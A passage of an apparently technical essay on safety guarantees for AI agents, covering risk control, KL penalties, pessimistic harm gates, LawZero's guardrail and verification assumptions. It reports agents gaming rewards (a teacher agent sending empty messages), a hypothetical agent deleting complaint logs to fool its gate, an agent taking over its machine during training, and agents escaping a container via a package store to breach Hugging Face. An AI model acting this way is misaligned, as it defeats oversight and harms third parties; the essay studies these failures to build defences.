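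The exact weights take the order of events into account. Each record's weight is the probability that it would have come last, given all the records and considering every order in which they could have arrived. Twenty records have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, so nobody can compute these weights for a log of useful size. Prinster and colleagues use a fast approximation that treats all the past policies as a single mixture. But their theorem assumes exact weights, and they don't bound the approximation's error.

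Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, offer a different approximation. They make a table with a row for each policy and a column for each record, and fill each cell with the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. They then apply the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to one. The last row contains the weights for the new policy.

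They also replace the average guarantee with a stronger one. Let $\ell(\lambda)$ be the true risk of candidate policy $\lambda$ and $\hat\ell(\lambda)$ its estimate. The largest underestimate among all the candidates is

$$T = \max_{\lambda}\,\bigl(\ell(\lambda) - \hat\ell(\lambda)\bigr).$$

The method adds to every estimate a margin that $T$ exceeds with probability at most $\delta$, and allows only the candidates that still meet the tolerance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every allowed candidate is safe, so the developer can pick the best of them without worrying about the optimizer's curse. This is a uniform error bound over a finite list of policies, which is far shorter than a list of every plan an agent could make.

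The developer doesn't know the true margin and has to estimate it by simulating random errors in the data. The practical guarantee therefore holds only in the limit as the number of rounds grows. Guo and colleagues report that the method kept risk at the target level in tests on repeated decisions, safe question answering and medical claims. The probability $\delta$ applies to each round separately, so a firm that updated its agent every week with $\delta = 5\%$ could see two or three updates a year exceed the tolerance.

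### When other people react to the new policy

Both methods assume that the situations the agent meets stay the same. Prinster and colleagues rely on the agent knowing exactly how its own choices will change, even though it can't predict how the world will respond. If suppliers behave differently once the agent changes its behavior, old records no longer show what its actions will lead to.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this problem in robotics. A car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a safety radius around it. When the car changes its driving, the pedestrian also moves differently, so a radius based on the old driving may be too small. After each round, the method finds the radius $q_j$ that covers enough of the recorded paths, then adds a margin for the coming change:

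$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + b\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert.$$

The constant $b$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. The new driving plan and the radius depend on each other, so the program either searches for a plan and radius that are consistent or uses a formula that gives a sufficient radius directly.

The extra margin doesn't make the radius grow from round to round, because the method starts with a very cautious radius. In a quadcopter simulation, the first radius was 8 m, while the recorded flights needed only 1.31 m. The formula reduced the radius only to 3.82 m in the next round, because a larger reduction would have changed the flight plan too much at once. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1 m.

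The pedestrian test shows why the margin is needed. With the margin, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted zone at least 90% of the time, which met the target. When the researchers recalibrated after every round but left out the margin, that rate fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. The quadcopter test is less informative about safety because no version had a collision, and the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

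The guarantee depends on the constant $b$, which an engineer can derive if small changes in the controls have limited effects. The office agent has no such constant, because changing one word of an email can change a supplier's answer from yes to no.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually limit departures from a base model with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a base policy $\pi_0$ is

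$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the trusted policy is the average logarithm of their likelihood ratio over the actions the new policy takes, measured in nats. During training, the developer subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward.

Limiting the KL divergence from the base policy, which is an average over actions, is weaker than limiting how much more likely any single action can become. A 1% quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely, so if the base policy fails once in a million times, the quantilizer fails at most once in ten thousand. Its divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. Another policy with the same divergence could fail 38% of the time, by making the harmful actions 380,000 times as likely and all the others 38% less likely.

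KL penalties do help safety in one way, because a policy with a finite KL divergence from the base policy never takes an action that the base policy never takes. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability without taking ratios. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the agent's reward, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

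### When the base policy is an imitator

In practice, the base policy is a model trained to predict what people do. The firm may trust its clerk, but the penalty keeps the agent close to an imitation of the clerk. Cohen and colleagues argue that this difference can make the penalty ineffective.

KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third while one is infinitely far from the other. Suppose the clerk never pays strangers, but the imitator, which is uncertain about the clerk's behavior, assigns a 1% probability to paying them. The clerk's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, and an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent sometimes pays strangers, so its divergence from the clerk is infinite.

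Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator, which considers every computer program that could be generating the clerk's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that describes the clerk has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until some event $E$ and then maximizes the agent's reward. No amount of data from before $E$ can distinguish the two. If the variant is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the original program's weight. When $E$ happens, the agent can switch to maximizing its reward, which adds about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator, and does so only once.

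To state this exactly, let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Let $U$ be the reward function, $v$ any target below the best achievable reward, $h$ the history so far, and $\xi$ the imitator. If $E$ has never happened before and happens now, some policy earns more than $v$ in expectation and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) \text{ bits.}$$

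The constant $d$ covers the code for planning and updating beliefs. The formula does not depend on how safe the clerk was. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. For an agent trained on the firm's mail up to the end of 2026, "the first email of 2027" is one such event.

Planning code might take thousands of bits, which would make this bound loose for a short task. But the divergence adds up over an agent's lifetime. Even a seemingly strict allowance of 10 nats per 256 tokens comes to about 39,000 nats over a million tokens.

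The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Training might not find it, and it is dangerous only if earning nearly the maximum reward is dangerous. No real model is an ideal imitator. A neural network might rule out strange behaviour that the ideal imitator treats as possible, or assign it far more probability than 20 bits of doubt would justify.

A likelihood-ratio limit also constrains the agent only relative to the imitator. If the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of the bad behaviour, a 1% quantilizer built on it has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The firm can rely on this bound if it has measured the imitator's own failure rate in the situations where it will use the agent, but not if it has only assumed that this rate matches the clerk's.

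### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024 with Mixtral, an open language model much weaker than current ones. Mixtral served as both the agent's base policy and the student in a written conversation where the agent played the teacher. A separate model rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation, because with an ordinary per-token penalty, the agent either never learned anything or ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy.

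The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5, and short turns left room for more turns. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of the budget on its first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent sent empty messages less reliably.

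When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it picked the untrained base model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Spreading the same total budget over longer conversations lowered the average divergence per token, but silences were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

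A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a quantilizer with $q$ of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers guess that fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, and from this they infer that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour to which its base model gives some probability. It doesn't test the part of the theory about new events, and the agent did nothing worse than ignore a student. The sample was small, with three trained agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little.

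### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but changes the imitator. The new imitator keeps a set of models of the clerk that are still plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

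Suppose two models of the clerk remain plausible when an invoice arrives from an unknown company.

| | Files the invoice | Asks the owner | Pays it | Requests help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Second model | 80% | 19% | 1% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 70% | 19% | 0% | 11% |

If one of the models in the set is correct, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the clerk does. An agent's divergence from the clerk is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so any upper limit on its divergence from the imitator also holds for the clerk. If the clerk would never take an action, the imitator gives it probability zero, and an agent with a finite KL budget can't take it. A limit on the likelihood ratio between the agent and the imitator also holds for the clerk, for the same reason. Pessimistic planners treat predictions about the environment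 in a similar way.

The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the threshold for dropping a model is less than $\delta$ times the correct model's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, the threshold must be below one in a hundred million. Such a low threshold also keeps many wrong models in the set, and each disagreement between them can lead to another request for help.

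These requests become rarer. The cubed probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so the probability can't stay above any fixed level. But it may fall slowly, since a probability of $t^{-0.34}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem and still be about 1% after a million steps. The limit on departures from human behaviour also restricts how far the agent can outperform the people it imitates.

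Nobody can compute the ideal version of this imitator, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues said that how to approximate it was an open question. They suggest that an ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same task, may be a step toward an approximation. But they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. If every network in the firm's ensemble had learned from the same clerk's mail, they might all agree on the wrong response to the first email of 2027, and the agent would not ask for help.

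## Planning against the worst model the data allow

The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the clerk gives it. A planner can apply the same caution to its world model. It keeps every model that is still plausible given the data, scores each action by the worst outcome any of them predicts, and takes the action with the best score. Unlike a shield, which needs one trusted model of the dynamics, this planner needs only a list of candidates that includes the true one.

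### Three models of one request

Suppose an approved supplier emails the office agent to say that it has changed banks. The agent considers updating the supplier's account number, which would send the firm's money to a thief if the email is fraudulent. Three world models remain plausible. Each has a posterior weight, the probability that the model is true given the data. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the model's prior weight (its probability before any data) times the probability of the data under that model, and the weights are scaled to add up to one.

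| World model | Posterior weight | Chance that the update causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Such requests are nearly always genuine | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Fraudsters send some of them | 0.09 | 2% |
| Someone has taken over this supplier's mailbox | 0.01 | 90% |

The average risk, with each model counted by its weight, is

$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.09 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.0117,$$

or about 1.2%. The worst case is 2% if the agent drops the takeover model as too unlikely, and 90% if it keeps it. A gate that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would therefore allow the update in the first two calculations and block it in the last.

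The average is the right figure if the weights are right. But more than three-quarters of it comes from the takeover model, so an error in that model's weight would change the average a lot. If the weight should have been 10%, the average would be about 9%. The worst case doesn't depend on the weight as long as the model stays on the list.

### What the worst case does to a search

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models the agent keeps, and $V_\nu(a)$ the value that model $\nu$ predicts for action $a$. The pessimistic choice is

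$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} V_\nu(a).$$

If the true model $\mu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$, the minimum can't exceed $V_\mu(a)$ for any action. The action the search selects is therefore worth at least its score, however many candidates the search compared. If one model wrongly predicts that a message will delight every supplier, that mistake doesn't raise the message's score, because the score comes from whichever model rates the message lowest. Predictions that are too pessimistic can lower the score, which makes the agent pass up good actions.

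If the true model is missing, the kept models may all overrate the same action, and a search can find that action. In the example, an agent that has dropped the takeover model estimates the risk at 2% when it may be 90%.

More data doesn't always help. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a fair coin, and the same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose an action causes harm half the time, but the agent considers only two models, with harm rates of 10% and 90%, and gives them equal weight at first. Each harmful outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% model by nine, and each harmless one divides them by nine, so the odds move up and down at random and never settle. Whenever there have been three more harmless outcomes than harmful ones, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the 10% model. An agent that drops models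 with a weight below 1% would then put the risk at 10%, when it is actually 50%.

When observations are independent, the weight often concentrates on the models that predict the data best, even if none of them is true. But a model can predict the firm's ordinary mail better than the other models do and still be badly wrong about fraud.

### Bounds on harm when nobody knows the true model

Bengio and Cohen's team wanted a gate that could limit the true probability of harm even when the true model is unknown. They assumed that the true model is on a finite or countable list and has a prior weight above zero. Each model $\nu$ on the list has posterior weight $w_t(\nu)$ after $t$ observations and gives action $a$ a probability of harm $h_\nu(a)$.

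Their bound for independent observations uses the model $\tilde\nu$ with the largest product $w_t(\nu)\,h_\nu(a)$. After enough data, the true model has the largest weight of all, and then

$$w_t(\mu)\,h_{\tilde\nu}(a) \;\ge\; w_t(\tilde\nu)\,h_{\tilde\nu}(a) \;\ge\; w_t(\mu)\,h_\mu(a).$$

Dividing by $w_t(\mu)$ shows that the true risk is at most $h_{\tilde\nu}(a)$. For the bank-details request, the three products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so the gate uses the takeover model's figure of 90%.

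The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so a developer can't tell when the bound begins to hold. It also requires every pair of models to predict different data. If two models differ only in their predictions about an action nobody takes, no amount of data will distinguish them. And an agent's observations are rarely independent, since each action affects what the agent observes next.

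The bound for dependent data avoids these problems. It starts from the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model's posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. This holds because the inverse of that weight can't rise on average when the data come from the true model. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse to a share price that never rises on average. The chance that such a price ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ can't exceed $\delta$, because otherwise a buyer could profit on average by waiting for that moment and selling.

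The gate therefore ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the likelier ones. Call the resulting list $\mathcal{M}_t$. If $\alpha < \delta\,w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is the true model's prior weight, then

$$\Pr\Bigl[\,h_\mu(a) \le \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} h_\nu(a) \text{ for every time } t \text{ and every action } a\,\Bigr] \ge 1-\delta.$$

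The bound can fail only if the true model is removed from the list, and that doesn't depend on which action the agent is considering. A search over $10^{20}$ plans therefore needs no more data than checking a single plan. Getting a uniform bound by testing each plan separately would take an infeasible amount of testing. This method avoids that by assuming that the true model starts on the list.

Suppose the three models of the supplier's email started with equal prior weights. A developer who wants 95% confidence can set $\alpha$ just below $0.05/3$, or about 1.7%. The takeover model has a weight of 1%, so it drops off the list and the bound is 2%. For 99% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.33%, so the takeover model stays and the bound is 90%. Whether the gate allows the update therefore depends on the chosen confidence level and prior weights.

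A simpler version of the theorem keeps every model and takes the largest value of $w_t(\nu)\,h_\nu(a)/(\delta\,w(\mu))$ over all models as its bound. This gives 54% at 95% confidence and 270% at 99%. The second figure is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

With a realistic list of models, $\alpha$ may have to be as low as the cautious imitator's threshold of one in a hundred million. Even if the most likely model had half the total weight, up to 50 million others could remain, and any one of them could block an action. The developer doesn't know the true model's prior weight, so has to guess how small $\alpha$ must be.

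### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these gates on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown random rewards. There were ten actions, each with a random subset of the same ten features. An action's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. The agent considered one model for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists and gave them equal prior weights.

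The bandit exploded and ended the episode if any reward exceeded a limit, which the researchers set near the average reward of a typical episode's best action. An action whose average reward equaled the limit had a 50% chance of causing an explosion each time the agent chose it. The agent therefore had a reason to prefer dangerous actions. An episode also ended after 25 choices or when the gate rejected all ten actions. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes.

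| Source of the gate's harm estimate | Explosions | Effect on useful actions |
|---|---|---|
| True model (possible only in a simulation) | Almost none with a strict risk limit, many with a limit of 10% | Generally more reward than with averaging |
| Average over all models | None with a strict limit, frequent with looser ones | Generally less reward than with the true model |
| Worst kept model, $\alpha$ close to 1 | Frequent | Few rejections |
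| Worst kept model, $\alpha$ close to 0 | Few | Almost every action rejected, little reward |
| Model with the largest weight times harm | Few | Similar to the row above |

Even perfect knowledge of each action's risk didn't prevent explosions when the gate allowed a 10% risk per choice. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times per episode would trigger an explosion in 93% of episodes. Like some shields, these gates limit the risk of each action but not the total risk over an episode.

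The dependent-data theorem applies only to the most cautious settings. The true model had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 1 in 20,000. With a large $\alpha$, the gate usually underestimated the risk of actions that exploded half the time.

With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the gate did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The comparison gave averaging an advantage, because the researchers drew the hidden lists from exactly the distribution the agent assumed. A developer whose prior weights are wrong has more reason to plan against the worst case.

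Some over-blocking may be unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without also blocking some that lack it. This applies to gates that must check arbitrary programs, such as those an agent might run from a shell, but not to a check on the amount of a payment.

### An agent that tampers with the record

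A gate that learns about harm from records may learn to predict the records instead. Suppose the firm counts a message as harmful when a complaint appears in its log, and the agent can delete complaints. One model predicts harm when a message has hurt someone, and another predicts it when the log contains a complaint. As long as the log is accurate, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.

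If the agent deletes a complaint, the next record fits the model of the log better than the model of real harm. The model of real harm, which is the true one, then loses weight, perhaps a lot. An agent that searches for actions with low predicted harm can then score well by deleting more complaints.

Pessimism offers some protection against the first deletion. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both models are very likely to stay on the list for as long as the log remains accurate. If tampering is also harmful under the model of real harm, the gate will block the first attempt, no matter when it occurs. This protection isn't guaranteed after a successful deletion, because the data no longer come from the true model. The developer also has to make sure that the list includes a model under which tampering is harmful.

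### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. At each step, the agent lists world models from most to least likely until their combined weight exceeds a number $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst model on the list. In the example of the supplier's email, which has three models, the list contains two of them when $\beta = 0.95$ and all three when $\beta = 0.995$.

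Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, because its models disagree most about unfamiliar actions. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent does the following:

1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights.
2. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world.
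3. It lets the mentor act if this amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin. It also does so if its own worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. They give no limit on how long this takes.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. It states that

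$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The proof uses a second model that behaves exactly like the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the second model's prior weight divided by the true model's. Nothing that happens before $E$ can distinguish the two models, so this ratio stays the same until then. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the second model stays on the agent's list of models, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case reward of zero, asks the mentor.

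The argument that KL penalties can fail used a similar twin, a variant of the clerk that changed its behaviour after $E$, which allowed the agent to do the same. In worst-case planning, the possibility that everything goes wrong after $E$ gives the agent a reason to avoid $E$.

If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.001, 99% confidence requires $\beta$ to be within $10^{-8}$ of 1. The mentor can raise the true model's weight, $w(\mu)$, by acting for a while before the agent takes over, but this can't change $c_E$.

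The theorem protects the firm from events that nobody has thought to describe. If nobody has ever switched off the payment checks, for example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't see any benefit in switching them off. But the agent is also cautious about harmless things that have never happened before. When the first email of 2027 arrives, any reply would be the first of the year, so the agent asks the owner. After the owner has replied and nothing terrible has happened, the agent can drop the twin in which the new year brings disaster.

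The theorem doesn't cover the mentor's actions, so it rules out $E$ only if the mentor wouldn't cause it either, including in situations that the agent's earlier actions set up.

Even with a high $\beta$, the agent can behave differently from its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads always earns twice as much as tails. However high $\beta$ is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer could eventually distinguish the agent from the mentor.

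No one can run this agent in general, because its list of models must be enormous before we can safely assume it includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter's main example covers roughly every world that a computer program could simulate, and no algorithm can compute the exact posterior weights for that list. They also consider lists of programs with limited time and memory, but the agent would still have to compare every policy against every surviving model. They say their agent is tractable only when the list is very simple, and offer it as a guide for approximations. They cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the absolute worst case did more harm than good.

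### Lower confidence bounds from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from a fixed log, without letting it try anything new. Many of its methods use a practical form of pessimism that doesn't require keeping a list of models. The learner estimates each action's value and subtracts a margin that is larger when the log contains fewer relevant examples. The result is a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true value is unlikely to fall below.

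This reverses the optimizer's curse in the earlier example of 1,000 equally good candidates, where the agent almost always picked an unusual action because the scores of unusual actions were noisier. To be 95% confident that none of the 1,000 scores is too high, a developer would subtract 3.9 times each action's error from its score. The highest score among familiar actions then falls from about 0.6 above the action's true value to 0.1 below it, and the highest among unusual actions falls from about 2.5 above to 1.4 below, so the agent picks a familiar action. It would usually do so even if every unusual action were worth one unit more, so this caution can make the agent reject better actions.

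Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the method to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. At each step $h$, it estimates the reward still to come for every state and action, subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and selects the action with the highest result. The margin is valid if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. Their main theorem states that, when this holds, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

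$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr].$$

If the margin is 0.01 at each of 20 steps along the best policy's path, the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins, or 0.4, when each step can earn up to 1. The sum includes only the states and actions on the best policy's path. The log can contain almost no data on thousands of bad actions without weakening the bound, because the algorithm gives them large margins and avoids them.

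*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short proof of the underlying idea. Let $\hat V$ be an estimate that never exceeds the true value of any policy, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate. Then

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*).$$

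The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the best policy's value. The theorem has a factor of 2 because an estimate may already be one margin too low before the algorithm subtracts another.

How much data this takes depends on how well the log covers the best policy. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) measures coverage by $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and takes an action there and how often the logged policy does. For a task with $S$ states, $H$ steps and $n$ logged runs, its algorithm loses at most about

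$$\sqrt{H^3 S\,C^*/n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best any method can do. Four times as much data halves the loss. If the best policy takes an action that never occurs under the logged policy, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound is useless. But if the two policies are similar, the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the number of possible actions, as *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes for a related algorithm. This would be a great advantage for an agent that can send any message.

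*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) again uses a set of world models and encodes pessimism as a constraint. The learned policy can compete with any policy the log covers, if the true model is in the class the learner considers.

These results all concern reward, so they cover a harm only if the reward penalizes it. A developer could give a reward of 1 for a run without a violation and 0 for any other run. The pessimistic score would then be a lower bound on the probability of a run without a violation, whichever policy the search selected.

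Finding a valid margin is the difficult part. Jin and colleagues derive one for environments where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. They also assume that the log comes from the environment where the agent will act. The office agent's mail doesn't fit a linear model with known features, and a fraudster who has read about the firm's new agent may not behave like anyone in the log.

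### LawZero's guardrail

Learned gates for today's agents generally don't compare rival models of the world. Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard, for example, relies on a single learned estimate of safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a guardrail closer to the Bayesian theory. The system, called Scientist AI, is meant to predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm and block the action if that probability is too high. It could also refuse questions whose premise is almost impossible, because a probability conditional on an event that can't happen is undefined.

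LawZero, a Montreal research organization whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build this system. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes posterior probabilities as the key ingredient of a guardrail for untrusted agents. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to existing models.

A formal safety case followed in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that learns from statements labelled by their source. For example, it treats "the supplier wrote that it has changed banks" as a record of what someone wrote, and must estimate the probability of the hypothesis that the supplier has changed banks. This is meant to keep it from simply repeating what people say. Its training must never reward it for the effects of its predictions on the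 world.

The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. It blocks the action if the natural logarithm of their ratio exceeds a set limit. Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% if the office agent leaves the supplier's bank details alone and averages 1.2% if it updates them. The odds of harm are then about 12 times as high with the update, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.5. A limit of 2 would block the update, and a limit of 3 would allow it.

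This rule averages over all the models, so it lacks the worst-case protection of the 2024 bound. If the Predictor underweights the takeover model by some factor, the guardrail will underestimate the risk by nearly the same factor.

The main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that conceals harm in pursuit of some goal. It states that

$$\Pr[\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}] \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

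$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such Predictors 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

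Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small. To cause a complex disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that coordination. The theorem doesn't prove that the quantities are small, and the paper doesn't provide a finished algorithm for labelling the training data.

By design, the argument excludes harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause, but one mistake may be enough when an agent searches. Suppose the office agent drafts 1,000 messages and submits the highest-scoring ones until the guardrail accepts one. A harmful draft can get through if the Predictor underestimates its risk, and the search can find that error without anyone coordinating it. The accuracy argument doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that overconfident predictions become rare among the questions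 the system usually receives. An agent that chooses its proposals by trial and error changes which questions the system receives. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions to future work.

They also leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. If the data included no case of a supplier's mailbox being hijacked, even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly might give the takeover model almost no weight.

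## Checking the assumptions a proof rests on

LawZero's Predictor can warn only of hazards that its data reveal, and every guarantee so far depends on a similar condition. A proof shows that no run enters the unsafe set if certain assumptions hold, and these assumptions are the proof's trusted base. A computer can check the logic, so a reviewer should spend most of their time on the trusted base.

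If harm is impossible when all the assumptions hold, then harm requires at least one of them to be false. The union bound gives

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \sum_i \Pr[\text{assumption } i \text{ is false}].$$

A firm that is 99% sure of each of five assumptions can conclude only that the risk of harm is at most 5%, however many plans the proof covers. A false assumption doesn't always lead to harm, but search makes harm more likely because the highest-scoring action may be one that gets past a broken barrier.

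| Assumption | Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe set names every harm that matters | Write down harmful runs, including past incidents, and see whether the specification rejects each one | Someone reports a harm in a run that the specification accepts |
| Every effect passes through the modelled interface | List every connection, shared service and password within the agent's reach, then have a tester with the same access try to get out | An outside record, such as a bank statement, shows an effect that the agent's ledger lacks |
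| The model covers timing, concurrency and other agents | Repeat the proof with several agents and with calls in any order | Runs that are safe separately cause a violation together |
| The deployed code is the verified code | After every release, compare a digital fingerprint of the running program with that of the verified one | The fingerprints differ, or the live gate allows a call that the proof forbids |
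| The verifier is sound | Ask it to prove something false, and check its proofs with a second program | It accepts the false claim, or the two programs disagree |

In 2026, agents repeatedly acted outside boundaries that their developers had assumed would hold. None of those systems had a formal safety proof, but a proof would have relied on the same assumptions.

### Harms the specification leaves out

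The office agent's unsafe set covers payments to strangers and payments above the cap. To test it, a reviewer can write short scenarios in which the agent causes harm, such as emailing the customer list to a competitor or deleting the only copy of a signed contract. The unsafe set includes neither, so the engineer must either add a rule for each or list it as a harm the guarantee doesn't cover. The exercise also reveals empty rules, because they reject none of the scenarios. The PocketFlow tests contained one such rule, which had no tool calls to check.

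A specification that describes only the result can miss harm in how the agent achieves it. OpenAI found an example when it reviewed its training runs in 2026. An agent had to give a post on a mock social media site a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was working on and used that control to change the time. OpenAI reports that the agent received a positive reward, which can reinforce such behaviour.

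Broader rules are harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against any action that may plausibly cause a person harm, which would need formal definitions of harm and causation. They concede that neither is easy to formalize, and suggest defining harm separately for each setting or checking a system against several specifications at once.

Once the agent is in use, complaints are the main sign that the proof left out a harm. They have to reach the reviewer by a route the agent can't alter, so that it can't hide the omission by deleting them.

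### A package store that led to the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, so safety depended on isolating the agents. Each run had its own container, a walled-off computing environment without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them request packages from an internal store between them and the public registries.

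The design assumed that the store would only hand out packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that agents used previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

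OpenAI's engineers thought of the interface as a request for a package and a package in return, but it also included everything the store's machine could reach. To allow for unknown flaws, a reviewer can assume that each supporting service may do anything its connections and passwords permit. Under that assumption, an attempt to prove that these agents couldn't reach the internet would have failed and revealed the store as the problem.

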